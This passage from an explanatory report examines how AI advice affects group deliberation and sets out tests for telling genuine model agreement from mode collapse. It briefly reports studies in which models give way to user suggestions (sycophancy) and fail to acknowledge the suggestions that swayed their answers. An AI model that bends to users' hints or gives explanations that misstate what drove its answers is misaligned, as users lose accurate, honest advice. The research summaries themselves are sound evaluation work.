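An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. In an experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed a policy on public broadcasting, work requirements for the Medicaid health programme or police use of live facial recognition.

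Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, which asked them what they believed, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had used the chatbot held better discussions, as measured by an index of justified arguments, respect and attempts to find agreement. About 62% of them scored above the median video group (d = 0.31). They also did better than groups that had written alone (d = 0.27), and the benefit appeared only where members disagreed at the start. The same language model acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged. However, the researchers report that its scores agreed closely with another model's and with human ratings of 108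 messages.

The chatbot did not make people change their opinions more overall. The figures below are in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average opinion change from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme opinions during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

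People who used the chatbot reconsidered earlier but ended up moving about as far as everyone else. The direction of change was also similar in all three conditions, which is good evidence that this chatbot did not steer people towards a particular side.

Opinions within groups converged most when people had prepared with the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have prepared people to build a deeper consensus. However, they report significance tests only for the convergence within each condition, so the differences between conditions could be due to chance. They also measure convergence only from the end of the preparation, which leaves out any earlier change in how far apart opinions were.

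The researchers note that ordinary assistants are designed to answer questions, not to ask neutral ones. Their result is encouraging for a council that sets up a chatbot to ask neutral questions, but we can infer little from it about councillors who ask an ordinary assistant for its opinion before a meeting.

### The comparison nobody has made

Only one of these experiments compared agreeing AI opinions with divided ones, and its participants made their decisions alone.

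| Study | Contact between participants | What differed between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and Baba | None | Number of AI advisers, their agreement and their human-likeness |
| Venerina and colleagues | Only with actors | One AI, with or without reasons, or six people |
| Chen and colleagues | Paired descriptions | Share of AI agents in the group |
| Habermas Machine | Through the mediator | AI or human mediator |
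| Fulay and colleagues | Recordings of others | AI interview and chart of opinions |
| Li and colleagues | Live text discussion | Chatbot, writing or video beforehand |

To test whether shared AI advice harms a group, researchers would need to compare groups whose members all consult one assistant with groups whose members consult different assistants or none. The questions should have known answers, and each person should record an estimate before the advice, after the advice and after the discussion. The researchers could then calculate every term in the diversity prediction theorem at each stage and see whether better individual estimates made up for the loss of variety.

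## How can robust agreement be told from mode collapse?

The council's officer can learn more about the four matching answers by changing the question and seeing whether the answers change, or by comparing them with a standard from outside the model. The table lists six ways to do this and what to expect from each.

| Test | Under robust agreement | Under mode collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Change an irrelevant detail | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
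| Change a decisive fact | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Count how often a panel splits | About as often as independent advisers would | Less often |
| Compare the reasons | Each answer depends on its own reasons | The reasons vary, but the answer doesn't depend on them |
| Measure errors on similar questions | Wrong answers scatter | The same wrong answers recur |
| Ask a matched group of people | People agree about as much as models | People's answers vary more |

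### Change an irrelevant detail

The officer could test the answer by renaming the shops or putting the environmentalist's question before the shopkeeper's. An answer based on evidence should stay the same. A collapsed model's answer should too, because it hardly depends on the question, so passing this test shows only that the answer is stable.

A changed answer can also mislead, because models react to almost any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the gender swap had no clear effect beyond that of rewording. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that alters about as many words. When they used this comparison to recheck an earlier study's evidence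 that patients' gender and writing style sway medical models, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. Using the same method, they did find gender bias when models inferred occupations from biographies.

A model may also give the same answer when a prompt changes a detail openly, but a different one when it has to infer the change. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas and conveyed the gender and race of a person involved through either a label or a logic puzzle the models had to solve. The information turned decisions against the person 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle than with the label, and turned them in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The shift remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles, although GPT-4o and two other models moved the other way.

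### Change a decisive fact

A decisive fact separates the two explanations much better than an irrelevant change does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an irrelevant change leaves a well-founded answer unchanged 90% of the time and a default answer unchanged 95% of the time. If the answer stays the same, the odds that it is well founded are multiplied by 0.90/0.95, which lowers them slightly. Suppose also that a decisive fact changes a well-founded answer 80% of the time and a default answer 10% of the time. If the answer changes, the odds that it was well founded become eight times as high.

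*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) applied this idea to 25 classic puzzles, using 149 variants that keep the familiar form but have different answers. Models repeatedly gave the original puzzle's solution. For example, a farmer who has only a goat to ferry needs one crossing, but a model that matches this to the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle may describe seven. Newer models may make this mistake less often.

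The officer should make the change rather than ask the model to predict its effect. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models that handle both images and text were given one of two inputs and predicted what they would answer with both. The researchers then tested two of the models with reworded prompts. In 52 of 64 comparisons, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted, and in four they changed less often.

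Even when the answer changes, the model may be reacting to the edit itself, so the officer still needs a paraphrase for comparison. The model may also be treating the new fact as a hint about what the user wants. In *FIGS* (2026), an evaluation of sycophancy in long conversations, the AI judge never marked a model down for keeping its position after relevant new evidence arrived, though it did so for a handwritten example. Refusing to update therefore seems rare in conversation, but a model that gives way to everything would also never be marked down for it. The officer can guard against this kind of compliance by stating the fact neutrally in a new conversation, then trying a fact that points the other way.

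### Count how often the panel splits

If five assistants are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will split, with at least two on each side, on 44% of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the officer's five assistants are this accurate but split on only 15% of a set of test questions. Part of the shortfall may arise because some questions are easier than others. If half the questions are so easy that every assistant gets them right, and each is right 40% of the time on the rest, average accuracy is still 70%, but independent assistants would split on only 29% of the full set.

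Sasahara and colleagues define the dissent deficit as the shortfall in disagreement that remains after adjusting for easy questions and unequal accuracy. In this example, it is the gap between 29% and 15%. They have not yet worked out how to use the size of the deficit to infer the strength of the dependence between advisers.

The adjustment can also hide a shared error if the officer judges difficulty by the assistants' own results, because a question they all get wrong for the same reason will look hard. Independent advisers who were nearly always wrong on that question would also agree, so the deficit would disappear. An outside measure of difficulty, such as how many planners answer correctly, avoids this.

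### Compare the reasons

If the shopkeeper's answer is based on deliveries and the environmentalist's on exhaust fumes, two separate reasons support the recommendation. Different explanations do not establish this, because a model can write a reason that had no part in producing the answer. People and models can also reach the same moral verdict for different reasons.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report what influenced them. They gave 11 leading models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to name any information their answer relied on. They then removed the suggestion and asked four more times. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but at most once in the four tries without it.

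Nine of the models credited influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%, respectively. No model's average accuracy across the two kinds of suggestion was above 66%, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own answers after correcting the lines that named its sources, and its score rose from 49% to 86%. When they instead trained it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 74% but its final answers stayed at 50%, so a user who read only the answers would not have benefited.

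The officer can remove information from the prompt without training a model. If an assistant gives the user's suggested answer even without seeing the suggestion, its agreement offers the user some independent support. If it gives the same recommendation without the viewpoint prompt, that viewpoint's agreement doesn't count as an additional vote, because the model would have recommended the same thing anyway.

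Removing a single reason can mislead when an answer has several good ones. If deliveries and parking each justify a partial closure, it would still be sensible without the delivery problem. The officer should therefore also try removing the reasons together.

### Measure errors on similar questions

Nobody can yet check whether the closure is a good idea, but the officer can ask the assistants about past traffic schemes with known results. If they give the same wrong answers, they may share errors about the high street too. Kohli's nine judges shared so many errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. Two 2026 methods test pairs of models for shared errors.

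Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, use the term "behavioral entanglement" for hidden dependence between models. For each question, Yᵢ and Yⱼ are 1 if the two models are wrong and 0 if they are right, pᵢ and pⱼ are their expected error rates at that level of difficulty, and a is the share of other models that answer correctly. Their index is the average over all questions of

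a · (YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ).

A joint failure counts for more on an easy question. If 90% of other models answer correctly and each of the two models being compared is expected to fail 10% of the time, a joint failure contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.89. If only 20% answer correctly and each of the two is expected to fail 80% of the time, it contributes 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.07. A second index measures whether two models pick the same wrong option more often than its popularity among other models would predict.

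Kuai and colleagues calculated both indices for 18 models on biology and psychology questions, then had three models judge answers to law and business questions. The more entangled a judge was with a model, the more of that model's wrong answers it tended to endorse, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two indices. On maths problems the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46. The 0.44 is fragile, because it falls to 0.03 without the weight a and to 0.28 if the weight is squared. Using entanglement to weight the judges' votes gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for weights based on accuracy alone and 84.7% for a plain majority.

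*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* looks for signs of dependence in models' ordinary writing. It had 38 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each and compared the answers with a compression program, which saves space by exploiting recurring patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of answer x and C(xy) is the size of two answers compressed together, the distance between them is

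(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.6. If they share more patterns and take only 550 bytes together, the distance is 0.3. The researchers repeated the calculation with each answer's bytes scrambled, and kept only the part of the distance that the scrambled versions did not explain. This part reflects the order of the text, not just which characters it contains.

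They then measured shared mistakes on ten tests with known answers, including the GPQA-Diamond science questions. Each model answered every question five times, so any two models have 25 pairings of answers per question. The score is the number of pairings in which both models gave the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one was wrong. Suppose the right answer is C. One model answers C twice and B three times, and the other answers C once, B three times and D once. They share a wrong answer in 3 × 3 = 9 pairings, and at least one is wrong in 25 − 2 = 23, so the score is 9/23, or 0.39. The researchers corrected these scores for chance, using the two models' error rates and how often other models made the same mistake.

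Models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. After controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was negative on all ten tests, averaging −0.22, and was −0.34 on GPQA-Diamond. Similarity of meaning alone had no clear relation to shared wrong answers, so two assistants that suggest similar slogans won't necessarily make the same factual errors.

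The GPQA-Diamond result uses 699 of the 703 possible pairs of 38 models. Because the pairs share models, they contain much less information than 699 independent observations would. A correlation of −0.34 also leaves most of the variation unexplained. The compression program processes text, not reasoning, and some of the patterns it finds may be formatting habits. The researchers have not tested whether choosing models that write differently makes a panel more accurate.

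Both methods also miss errors that every model has learned, though they can find two models that are unusually alike. They use other models to estimate how hard a question is or how tempting a wrong answer is. If every model makes the same error, the question will look hard and the error tempting, so neither method will count the shared error as dependence.

### Compare with a matched group of people

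As with the metaphors for time, researchers need people's answers to the same question to tell whether the question itself allows little variety. Few studies of long answers include a matched group of people.

Human survey answers written without AI are getting harder to find. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 30% to 90% of responses to online surveys may be inauthentic or fraudulent, and a study in which AI helped with up to 45% of submissions. AI-written answers would make people look more like models and so hide mode collapse. In the survey of American students, the share naming an oak would have risen from 31% to about 60% if models, which nearly always name an oak, had written 45% of the answers.

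A good comparison also covers how answers change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas to stress the consequences, describe suffering vividly or replace a stranger with someone close (*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*). Across 22 models, most of the shifts were toward breaking a moral rule, by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to consequences, while the 132 people surveyed responded most to personal relationships, with a shift of 12 points compared with 8 for consequences. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so that ranking may not hold more widely. But models that matched people's verdicts on the original dilemmas did not always match how those verdicts changed, which testing only the original dilemmas would have missed.

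### The high street with invented results

Suppose the officer asks two assistants, A and B, for a shopkeeper's recommendation 20 times under each version of the question. The table shows how many replies recommend a six-month partial closure. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the question | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 19 |
| One sentence reworded | 18 | 19 |
| Shops renamed | 18 | 18 |
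| The town has just finished an identical trial | 2 | 17 |
| Every shop takes deliveries at the rear | 7 | 18 |

Both assistants' answers stay about the same when the shops' names change. When the council has already run a trial and would learn little from an identical one, B still recommends it 17 times out of 20, so it is probably repeating a default. A stops recommending a trial in that case. It also moves towards full closure when the delivery problem is removed, which suggests that deliveries did affect the answer it gave as a shopkeeper.

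The officer would then remove the main reason behind each of A's other three answers, such as the distance from the disabled resident's parking bay. If each answer changes, A's four recommendations agree for different reasons, not out of habit. They still aren't four independent recommendations, because they share any errors A learned in training.

### When there is no answer key

Counting splits and measuring errors both require knowing how often advisers are right, so neither works for open or contested questions. For an open question, such as choosing a slogan, the most useful comparison is with people's answers. The officer can also change a fact that should matter, such as by adding a harbour to the description of the street, and see whether the slogans change.

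Four of the tests can still be used on contested questions. Kilov and colleagues added unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories to 1,000 moral cases. Eight models then listed a different number of morally relevant features, but the content of the lists stayed similar. This comparison needs no answer key, but a model that listed the same generic concerns for every case would also pass.

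Changing a decisive fact works as a test if people who disagree about the verdict agree on which way the change should move it. A driver and a cyclist may disagree about closing the high street to cars but both accept that a new car park nearby strengthens the case for closing it. If they disagree about that too, the test only measures whether the model shares the test designer's values.

The officer can remove a reason and compare the model's answers on any contested question, because this test compares those answers only with one another. A matched group of people can show which positions the model leaves out, but not which position is right. The officer can still measure errors on the factual parts of the dispute.
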